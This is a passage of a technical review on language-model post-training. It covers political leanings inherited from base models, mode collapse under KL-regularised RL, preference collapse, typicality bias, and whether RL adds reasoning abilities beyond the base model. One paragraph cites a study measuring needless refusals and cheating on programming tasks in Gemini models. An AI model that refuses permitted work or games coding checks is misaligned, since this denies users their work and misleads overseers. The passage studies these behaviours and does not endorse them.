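Other studies found almost no political leaning in base models for aligned models to inherit. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed models on a scale based on US election surveys from 2022 and 2024. The pretrained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 were near the political centre, except that Llama fell between weak and strong Democrats on the 2022 survey. The instruction-tuned versions of all three were close to strong Democrats on both surveys. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) likewise found that pretrained models scored near zero on its measure of bias and that instruction-tuned models were clearly to the left.

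Part of the conflict probably comes from measurement. Suppose a pretrained network ignores the question and answers at random 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise takes the left-leaning side. It would score 0.2 on a scale where 1 means complete consistency. Fine-tuning that only taught it to follow instructions would raise the score to 1 without changing its political leaning. *Only a Little to the Left* reports large statistical uncertainty for the pretrained models because they answered poorly, and Ceron and colleagues also found weak signals in pretrained models.

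Random answering can't be the whole explanation. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reversed the order of the options, and the pretrained models near the centre still gave the same most common answer to more than 85 per cent of questions, so their centrist answers were stable. Post-training seems likely to have given these models a real leaning, although comparing the first and last versions can't show which stage added it.

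### Preference pairs that agree about politics

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined the stages of post-training separately. They fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on one of two popular collections of example answers, then applied PPO, DPO or SimPO. At intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

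Supervised fine-tuning quickly changed the answers, and the direction depended on the examples. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, which is known for cautious replies, and 72 per cent of its relevant examples were neutral. Training the smallest Llama model on it raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. In Alpaca, a synthetic collection, 67 per cent of the relevant examples took a supportive stance, and training on it raised the share of supportive answers by 15 percentage points. Neither collection was meant to teach opinions, but in these cases the examples replaced much of the pretrained network's leaning.

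Preference training on two standard datasets then had a smaller effect. Bhatia and colleagues call it minimal, which is fair for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 13 points, but on climate change the share of supportive answers rose by 20 points under PPO and 27 under SimPO.

They attribute the small effects to the data, because in most pairs the preferred and rejected responses took similar stances and differed in length, tone or style. This fits the earlier result that equally rewarded responses keep their prior odds.

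To test the explanation, they built 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. They trained some models to prefer support and others to prefer opposition. DPO strongly increased support for immigration when the preferred responses supported it. When the preferred responses opposed it, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition, which did not become the most common stance. SimPO produced smaller shifts.

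A posterior can show the same asymmetry, because a reward that favours the less common stance can shrink the base model's preference for the more common one without reversing it, as in the earlier political example. Bhatia and colleagues instead suggest that DPO's training signal is weak when the base model disfavours the preferred response, but this explanation has the same weakness as Cha and Cho's, since DPO initially gives every pair equal weight.

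They also report that a smaller β kept DPO closer to the base model, although a smaller β moves the posterior further from it. One possible reason is that the gradient of the DPO loss is proportional to β, so lowering β can also slow training. If so, the model was still far from the posterior when training ended.

PPO hardly changed the model's stance in either condition. Support for immigration changed by 0 points when the preference pairs favoured it and by −2 when they favoured opposition. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and a smaller β did allow more change. But at β = 0.1, a reward difference of just one unit between the two stances would multiply the odds of the favoured one by 22,000. So either the posterior was close to the base model, because β was large or the reward model had learned little from the pairs, or PPO had not reached the posterior.

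### When two base models get the same training

Another way to test for inheritance is to give different models the same preference training and see whether they become alike. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model on two preference datasets, using DPO and PPO on each dataset, for eight runs in all.

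Their test was about tact. Someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five, for example, and asks an expert how it tasted. The model chooses what the expert would say from eight options, such as a blunt description or a softened negation like "not amazing". The researchers used many such choices to estimate how much weight each model put on conveying the truth, on the listener's feelings, and on appearing to strike a particular balance between the two. They took the method from psychologists, who had used it to explain people's answers to the same kind of question.

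Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did, and this difference lasted through training on either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, with either PPO or DPO. UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, increased the weight on information, while HH-RLHF, which emphasises harmlessness, increased the weight on feelings. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The two models did not converge on the same profile, except that under PPO the balance that a model tried to project ended near 0.7 in all four runs. Under DPO, this balance still differed between the two models.

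The runs started from models that their developers had already instruction-tuned, so the lasting differences may come from that stage as well as from pretraining. The runs were also short, with a single pass through the preference data. All the PPO runs used ArmoRM, one of the Llama-based reward models that Christian and colleagues examined. Adding a Qwen-based reward model would have tested double counting directly, because each language model could then have been trained with a related reward model and an unrelated one.

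Much of the behaviour of the largest models in this literature also comes from the supervised stage. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), by an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and compared the results with the released models, which had gone through further stages such as RL. The two versions behaved very similarly in tests of harmful answers, needless refusals, cheating on programming tasks and choices in ethical dilemmas, so in Gemini most of these traits were already in place before RL. The team had not expected this and does not extend the claim to other model families.

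## Why do aligned models lose variety that the base model had?

An aligned model can keep its base model's leanings and still give less varied answers. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that Qwen3 chooses Wednesday about 80 per cent of the time when a user asks for a random weekday, and that four cities make up 75 per cent of Gemma-3's answers when a user asks for a city. Researchers call this mode collapse because the model concentrates on one or a few modes (peaks) of the distribution of good answers.

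"Mode collapse" has two meanings, which explains some apparent contradictions. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, while GX-Chen and colleagues argue that RL with a KL penalty is designed to produce it. The proof shows only that every response keeps some probability, even if that is only one in a trillion. GX-Chen and colleagues want every high-reward response to have a high probability.

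Some narrowing happens before reweighting begins, so any variety the fine-tuned model has lost is already missing from π0. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave models prompts that called for an even choice between options, and the models picked the same option in more than 94 per cent of calls. The paper attributes this to post-training to follow instructions. But supervised fine-tuning need not reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models start out too varied and that fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety.

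Any further loss of variety may occur either because the posterior itself is narrow (a target error) or because training misses a broader posterior (an approximation error).

### When the target is narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues defend the first explanation. They count two familiar results as collapse: a small β concentrates the posterior on the top-scoring response, and equally rewarded answers keep the same relative odds they had in the base model. Only the small-β result is a loss of variety, because in the other case the base model already favoured one answer.

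In simulations by GX-Chen and colleagues, both directions of the KL penalty produced targets with two peaks at some values of β and one peak at others, so the direction alone doesn't explain the loss of variety. Many researchers had blamed the direction because of a common rule that minimising KL(π‖π*) makes a model settle on one mode of the target, while minimising KL(π*‖π) makes it cover them all. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this rule holds when the model can't represent the target, for example when a single bell curve has to fit two peaks. A flexible enough model can match the target in either direction. Reversing the KL penalty in RL changes the target itself, to the form given earlier for GRPO.

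*The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) argues that the choice matters more than this. Its penalties use samples from the initial model, and they improved success on mathematics and database queries, both on a single attempt and over several. The two positions are compatible, because a penalty computed on the initial model's samples keeps correcting the trained model on answers it has stopped producing, which could help training even if the target were no broader.

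### Raising the reward of rare good answers

If the target is too narrow, a developer can change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which leaves responses below a quality threshold alone. Among the good responses in a batch, it picks the one that the base model finds most likely, called the anchor z, and gives every good response y the reward

r(z) + β · log[π0(z)/π0(y)].

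The bonus for rarity exactly cancels the prior. Substituting this reward into the posterior formula gives the same value, π0(z)·exp(r(z)/β), for every good response, so all of them become equally likely. Suppose the base model gives one correct answer 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent, both with a reward of 1, and wrong answers earn 0. At β = 0.1, the ordinary posterior gives the two correct answers probabilities of 94 and 6 per cent. MARA adds 0.27 to the second answer's reward, so each gets 50 per cent.

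They first tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random, giving a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Under ordinary KL-regularised RL, all but one run ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model favoured. Many of the MARA runs produced both about equally often.

This experiment supports the remedy better than it supports the diagnosis. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the posterior would have kept the base model's proportions of 1s and 2s. A run that ended with only 2s certainly did not match the posterior, and a run that ended with only 1s matched it only if the base model almost never produced a 2.

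The second test used open-ended requests and a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B. GRPO and RLOO are ordinary RL algorithms. The last column gives an estimate of how many of ten responses to a prompt were different in kind.

| Training | Score from a separate reward model | Variety of phrases | Variety of meaning | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
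| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Ordinary RL made responses less varied in meaning but more varied in phrasing. It hardly changed the number of distinct responses (standard error about 0.25). MARA with the reversed penalty did best overall, but it didn't restore the variety of meaning.

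In the third test, models that write molecules as strings of text had 10,000 reward evaluations to find promising drug candidates. In four comparisons, MARA found 4 to 12 per cent more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method, REINVENT, and two of these differences were statistically significant. The advantage depended on the settings. In the hardest of the four comparisons, REINVENT with a different value of one parameter found 1,488 molecules, more than MARA found at any of the three values tried. MARA's molecules were also no more varied in their broad structure than REINVENT's.

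MARA cancels the prior among all responses above the threshold, so the prior no longer protects against rare responses that the reward model scores too highly. Such a response would become as likely as the best ordinary one, a drawback that these tests were not built to measure. MARA also equalises the probabilities of strings rather than ideas, so an idea that the model can phrase in a thousand ways still gets far more probability than an idea with only one phrasing.

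### Preference collapse

The posterior can also narrow the range of opinion. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, ask whether an aligned model reproduces the split of opinion among raters. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer answer A and 30 per cent prefer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward is log(0.7/0.3), so at β = 1 the reward multiplies the odds of A by 7/3. If the base model already gives A 90 per cent of the time, the posterior odds are

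9 × 7/3 = 21 to 1,

or about 95 per cent to 5. The reward model is perfect in this example, and the answer that three raters in ten prefer still appears only once in 22 responses. The base model's habit has acted as an extra vote. At β = 0.1, the odds would be about 43,000 to 1. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the model virtually ignores minority preferences, preference collapse.

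It isn't obvious that a model should reproduce a split in raters' votes. Xiao and colleagues ask for this only on prompts with no single correct answer. Even on those prompts, a 70–30 vote could mean that the raters belong to two camps, or that they all slightly prefer the same answer and sometimes waver. The Bradley–Terry model treats these cases alike, but only the first includes a minority whose view could be lost.

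To remove the base model's vote, they replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, the average of −log π(y|x). The objective becomes

E_π[r(x,y) − log π(y|x)],

and its maximiser is proportional to exp(r), which gives the two answers exactly 70 and 30 per cent. They prove that, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, this is the only regulariser of its kind to match preferences.

As with the simplified SimPO loss discussed earlier, only the reward in this target favours readable text. OPT-1.3B stopped writing natural sentences when trained on it. Its perplexity, a measure that rises as the tokens become less predictable, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the base model, and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

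They evaluated this version by sampling pairs of responses and measuring the KL divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's. At β = 1, the divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

These falls are weak evidence that the method restores a range of opinion. With Llama, the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and the reported entropy, which appears to be an average per token, fell from 1.05 to 0.79. Longer responses are less probable, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length explain the base model's lopsided preferences within pairs. On this measure, the model would appear to have an extreme preference for a 20-word response over a 60-word response that expresses the same opinion.

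Later work shows that entropy bonuses in general have limits, though it doesn't test this version. GX-Chen and colleagues note that an entropy bonus with coefficient η gives a target proportional to exp(r/η), so when η is small, an output with slightly higher reward again gets most of the probability. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to move around a grid with four equally good regions. Even with an entropy bonus, the model trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one of them.

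### When raters prefer familiar text

In the example of the 70:30 vote, the raters' opinions were unrelated to the base model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that real raters tend to prefer text that the base model already makes likely. Psychologists have found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, and a base model gives such text a high probability. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this preference "typicality bias".

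If the bias has strength κ, it adds κ · log π0(y|x) to the reward, as a leaning inherited from the base model does, so the posterior again raises the prior to the power 1 + κ/β. But this bias comes from the raters, so a more accurate reward model reproduces it more faithfully. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that collecting more comparisons doesn't remove it either.

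Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated κ of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. The researchers didn't match the pairs on clarity or completeness, so some of what they call bias may be a reasonable preference for better writing.

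The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a response of 100 tokens, a κ of 0.57 per token is equivalent to 0.0057 for the whole response. An example with four equally good jokes shows how large the difference is.

| | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 | Joke 4 |
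|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| β = 0.1, κ = 0.0057 (power 1.06) | 41% | 30% | 20% | 9% |
| β = 0.1, κ = 0.57 (power 6.7) | 87% | 13% | 0.8% | 0.01% |

For 100-token responses, a typicality bias of the measured size would therefore cause severe collapse only if β were much smaller, such as 0.001, or if the reward also favoured typical text in other ways.

Their remedy changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes with a probability for each, instead of a single joke. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct requests and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Direct requests to name a US state kept returning a few answers, such as California and Texas. When asked for states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities that were close, on average, to the frequencies of the names in a large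 pretraining corpus. The aligned model can evidently still produce the alternatives. But the result can't show why requests for a single answer lose variety, because changing the prompt also changes the posterior.

### How training narrows a broad target

Several papers from 2026 locate the loss in training on expected reward. In the simple model of gradient ascent described earlier, a response's score rises in proportion to its probability p times its advantage a, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Sinha and colleagues derive from this how the odds between two responses change:

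d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = p₁·a₁ − p₂·a₂.

Two correct answers with the same reward have the same advantage, but the more common one has the larger p, so the odds in its favour grow. Suppose a model starts with two correct answers at 30 and 20 per cent and one wrong answer at 50 per cent. The posterior keeps the odds between the correct answers at 3 to 2. Without a KL penalty, the equations give odds of about 4.8 to 1 when accuracy reaches 99 per cent, and about 13 to 1 at 99.9 per cent. The odds grow even without sampling noise. In practice the model learns from random batches, and *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that GRPO amplifies any imbalance in them.

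Sinha and colleagues go too far in concluding that collapse is inevitable whatever the optimiser or KL penalty. Their theorem leaves out the KL penalty, and when the penalty's weight β is above zero, the only optimum is the posterior, which includes both answers. A weak penalty may still act too slowly to matter if training is short. The optimiser matters too. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with the natural gradient, an update that changes the log-odds at the rate a₁ − a₂, so equal rewards leave the odds unchanged.

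Their remedy is to divide each reward by the frequency of the outcome. If six of eight sampled answers are A and two are B, and all are correct, each A gets a reward of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each B gets 4. Training then settles where probability is proportional to reward. This cut the distance to the intended distribution from 0.028 to 0.003 in the two-dimensional grid, but only from 0.00052 to 0.00037 in four dimensions. The method requires a way to recognise when two samples have the same outcome, which is easy for a final number but hard for an essay. It also gives mediocre outcomes substantial probability, since an outcome with half the top reward is half as likely as the best one.

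Other methods reward variety more selectively. *DSDR* (2026) gives a diversity bonus only to correct answers, which also keeps GRPO learning when every answer in a group is correct. *Forty Shades of Blue* trains one model to map each numbered mode token in the prompt to a different region of good answers.

Losing variety can eventually lower accuracy. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) group a model's solutions into strategies, which are sets that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. They prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and response length, GRPO and two similar algorithms concentrate on a single strategy. In their experiments, accuracy on competition mathematics rose and then dropped abruptly, even in runs with a KL penalty. The posterior can't explain the drop, because reweighting by a correctness reward never lowers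 accuracy on a prompt. Their method, which prompts the model with different strategies and balances how fast it learns them, avoided the drop and improved accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points.

They also prove that, even with a KL penalty, the target can put almost all its probability on one strategy if that strategy's lead in reward is large compared with β. This result depends on treating each strategy as a single item. Suppose one strategy succeeds 90 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent, and these success rates are the rewards. At β = 0.01, the lead of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the first strategy over the second by about 22,000. The posterior over individual solutions keeps the successes of both strategies, so it multiplies those odds by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. A network that can't separate a strategy's good solutions from its bad ones may behave more like the first calculation,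 but the narrowing would then come from the network's limits, not from the response-level target.

### Telling the two apart

The weighted pool of base-model responses described earlier can also show how varied the posterior is. A developer can sort the responses into kinds of answer and compare each kind's weighted share with its share of the trained model's responses. If the weighted pool is as narrow as the trained model's output, the target itself lacks variety, but if the pool is much broader, training has lost variety that the target has. The estimate requires the same β and reward model as in training, and enough draws that a few heavily weighted responses don't dominate the pool.

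Typicality bias would show up in this test as a narrow target. To identify it as the cause, the developer would also have to check whether the reward rises with the base model's log-probability among responses that independent judges rate equally good.

Repeating the training with different random seeds gives a second clue. If the posterior is narrow, every run favours the same answer, whereas sampling noise can lead different runs to favour different answers. Training with a constant reward, as described earlier, is a clearer check, because any consistent loss of variety must then come from training.

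Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, separated the two causes in a simulation where they could calculate the target. It had 100 possible actions, with two equally rewarded regions. GRPO covered both regions at every β above zero. They also tested self-distillation, in which a copy of the model sees a correct answer and serves as the teacher. That method collapsed onto one region at every β. A stronger penalty couldn't help here because the method's optimum favours answers resembling the one the teacher sees, which is usually a common one.

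They then trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through a graph, where they could count the different kinds of route. Self-distillation again produced the least variety. GRPO's variety was also fairly low, but a bonus for using different routes raised it considerably. They didn't calculate the posterior for this task, so GRPO's low variety could have come from the base model's preference for certain routes or from training.

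## Can reweighting give a model abilities that its base lacks?

Strictly speaking, reweighting can't add abilities, because any output with zero probability under the base model still has zero probability afterward. But language models seldom assign exactly zero, so this rules out very little. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that with an astronomical number of attempts, even tokens picked at random would form a correct solution.

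The formula can also make a very rare solution common. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts. At β = 0.1, the posterior solves it 2 per cent of the time, and at β = 0.05, 99.8 per cent of the time. But training must first find the solution, and an algorithm that samples eight responses per prompt would have to return to this problem about 125,000 times, on average, to produce one success. In practice, the outcome depends on whether the base model succeeds often enough for correct answers to appear in training, and whether training on some problems makes success more common on others.

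### Pass@k curves that cross

Researchers usually study this question with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single answer is correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1 per cent and a pass@256 of 92 per cent. As *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) points out, pass@k shows only whether a model can reach a correct solution, not how it divides its probability among the possible answers.

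Yue and colleagues compared models on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, before and after RL with automatic checkers. Their mathematics models had no supervised fine-tuning between pretraining and RL. The RL models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

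They also followed one GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, with 2,000 training problems and 821 held-out problems from the same collection.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
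| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's scores, since AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000 and each model had up to 1,024 attempts. To check, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. The base model also overtook the RL model with more attempts in programming, where guesses rarely pass the tests.

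Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model bounds what current RL can achieve. But reweighting by correctness never lowers accuracy on a prompt, so the posterior's pass@k can't fall below the base model's at any k. The RL model's lower pass@256, which occurred even on the training problems, is therefore an error in approximating the posterior. Lost variety explains only part of this error, because the RL model still had the lower pass@k after the researchers raised its sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's.

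The runs also fell short of the posterior at k = 1. At β = 0.001, which the researchers tried, the posterior would almost always solve any problem that the base model solves once in 256 attempts. Its pass@1 on the training problems would be at least 67 per cent, whereas GRPO without a penalty reached 42.5 per cent. Adding the penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. The crossing curves are good evidence about the training algorithms of 2025 but much weaker evidence about the limits of reweighting.

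### How much is already there?

Another approach is to sample the base model more often on problems that it appears to solve only after RL. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after RL. With 64 random samples per problem, the base model solved all 29. Even a single sample was correct 23.5 per cent of the time.

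RL partly taught the model to format its answers. In a related model, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0 to 17.5 per cent, while the share that were correct regardless of format changed much less.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed only the first two tokens of each response and let the base model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the tokens were a full stop with two line breaks and then "Okay". This raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42 to 78 per cent, while a version trained with RL scored 75. For Qwen3-14B, opening with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72 to 87 per cent. The researchers chose each cue without using correct answers, by taking 20 openings that the model was already likely to write and picking the one whose sampled answers agreed with each other most.

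Fixing an opening is a case of yes/no conditioning. Half of Olmo's correct answers already began with the full stop and line breaks, compared with 14 per cent of its wrong ones, so reweighting towards correct answers also favours this opening. RL similarly raised the opening's probability from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen, but hardly changed the models' later predictions when the preceding text was the same.

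Late in pretraining, however, the developers of the Olmo base model had also trained it on synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning, 83 per cent of which opened with "Okay". Wang, Dravid and colleagues repeated a shortened version of this stage after replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data. Accuracy was then 37.2 per cent when answers opened with "Chicken", compared with 2.4 per cent without the replacement. RL had little to add here because the developers had already trained the base model on worked reasoning. A model trained only on ordinary web pages might not reason as well after a two-token cue.

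### Sampling from a sharpened base model

If RL only sharpens the base distribution, sampling from a sharper version of that distribution should work about as well as RL. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by raising the probability of each whole response to the fourth power and rescaling. The result is a posterior with β = 1/3 and the base model's own log-probability as the reward, so it needs no checker or training.

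Raising the probabilities of whole solutions to a power differs from sampling at a low temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and another leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. Raising whole solutions' probabilities to the fourth power gives the first opening 84 per cent of the probability. Raising token probabilities to the fourth power gives it only 16 per cent, because the second opening is more likely overall, at 0.6.

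Karan and Du sampled with a Markov chain, much as QAlign does. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science (GPQA). They trained the GRPO version on mathematics only.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpened base model | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
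| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Sharpening came close to GRPO and, on MATH500, kept the base model's pass@k at large k. It also generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, and sampling at a low temperature alone gave most of the gain. Its largest lead over GRPO, 73 to 13 per cent on programming with Phi-3.5-mini, is misleading because GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21 per cent.

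Later work has been less favourable. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that these samplers don't converge to the sharpened distribution and behave more like a search for likely text. Training models to match that distribution faithfully gave only modest gains, which varied between models, and best-of-N did as well or better.

The gap is clearer on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used 120 AIME problems on which RL had raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. Sharpened sampling gave no consistent improvement. Starting the base model's responses with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2 per cent. The researchers then let the base model write, but used the RL model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4 per cent of positions. This raised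 the score to 18.4 per cent. Using the base model's own first choice at those positions gave only 14.7 per cent, so much of the benefit came from the tokens RL had taught the model to prefer.

The mixed text also solved 67.5 per cent of problems within 256 attempts, against 61.4 per cent for the RL model, so RL's accuracy can be reached with less loss of variety. How much the opening contributes seems to depend on the model or the RL run, because Wang, Dravid and colleagues found that a cue made the larger Qwen3-14B as accurate as its RL version on AIME too.

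### New combinations of old skills

The experiments so far test abilities that the base model may have picked up from its training data. To test whether RL can create an ability, researchers need to know what the model has already learned. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model separate functions that transform strings of characters, but withheld combinations such as f(g(x)). RL then taught the model to combine the functions, and this skill carried over to new settings.

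*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes an experiment with an artificial language of rewriting rules, where the researchers knew the whole pretraining distribution. After RL that rewarded only correct final answers, the model solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more samples. Fine-tuning the pretrained model on its own correct answers helped at first, but the gains levelled off.

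These results are consistent with the posterior formula, which applies to each prompt separately. Because all prompts share the same weights, learning to solve two-step problems can make the model more likely to solve three-step problems before training has sampled any three-step solution.

*Composition-RL* (2026) provides some direct evidence of this transfer. It trained models on pairs of problems in which solving the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 40 per cent after RL on ordinary problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78 and 58 per cent. Because these are averages, they don't show whether the base models could already solve the chains occasionally.

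Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with unfamiliar structures. They mastered balanced expressions before long one-sided chains.

In other experiments, models trained with RL failed to combine skills they already had. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL often raised accuracy on separate mathematical skills above 69 per cent, but in almost all cases the models couldn't solve problems that needed two skills together. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended the ability to chain calculations from two parts to between three and five when supervised fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part.

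*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar contrast on chains of four string functions. Direct RL stayed below 3 per cent accuracy, while supervised training on combinations reached about 40 per cent, which RL then raised to about 50. The choice of training problems also matters. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks improved the separate skills more than training on the separate skills improved the combined tasks.

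### Longer training, outside help and earlier starts

Some gains appear only with longer training. After a run seemed to have levelled off, Du and colleagues continued it for another 2,000 steps, and the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. They also cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which prolonged RL expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

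GRPO gets no reward signal from a problem if every sampled answer to it is wrong, so more steps don't help with that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a stronger teacher to address this. In each of three rounds, they sorted problems by how many attempts the current model needed, up to 256. They picked ten problems that the model could barely solve and ten that were slightly too hard for it, fine-tuned it on the teacher's solutions to those, and then ran GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty.

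Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, RL with a teacher's solutions raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Reweighting can't account for all of this gain, because the teacher's solutions added information from outside the base models. The solutions may have helped mostly by giving RL its first successes to reinforce.

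In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied RL much earlier than usual, to checkpoints saved while pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. After only 4 billion tokens, RL raised pass@1 on school mathematics from about 2 to about 18 per cent, excluding some early runs that failed. RL applied directly to the checkpoints also raised pass@32. When supervised fine-tuning came first, RL raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

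They conclude that the narrowing seen in other studies comes from the supervised stage. That can't be the full explanation, because Yue and colleagues saw pass@k curves cross in mathematics models that had not gone through supervised fine-tuning. The two studies also tested different ranges of k, and a model that leads at k = 32 may still fall behind at k = 256.

Pure reweighting can also raise pass@32. If RL raises a problem's success rate from 1 to 20 per cent, pass@32 rises from 28 to 99.9 per cent, even though the base model could already solve the problem. On harder problems, direct RL did less well until the researchers added 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to pretraining. The added tokens increased the gain from RL far more than quadrupling the model's size did.

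### Whole solutions and their parts

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring two things before RL begins. Full-solution support is how often the base model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of samples. Primitive coverage is how well it performs each step when the prompt supplies the intermediate result and names the operation. Qu measures coverage by the success rate of the weakest step, since one unreliable step can spoil a solution.

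If the model does well on both the individual steps and whole problems, RL can amplify solutions that already occur. If it can perform the steps but hardly ever completes a solution, its main difficulty is combining them, and RL may need help from examples, hints or easier problems. If it can't perform the steps either, it needs more training on them first. A model that solves whole problems but fails on the steps has probably found another way to solve the problems, or the tests of the steps are faulty.

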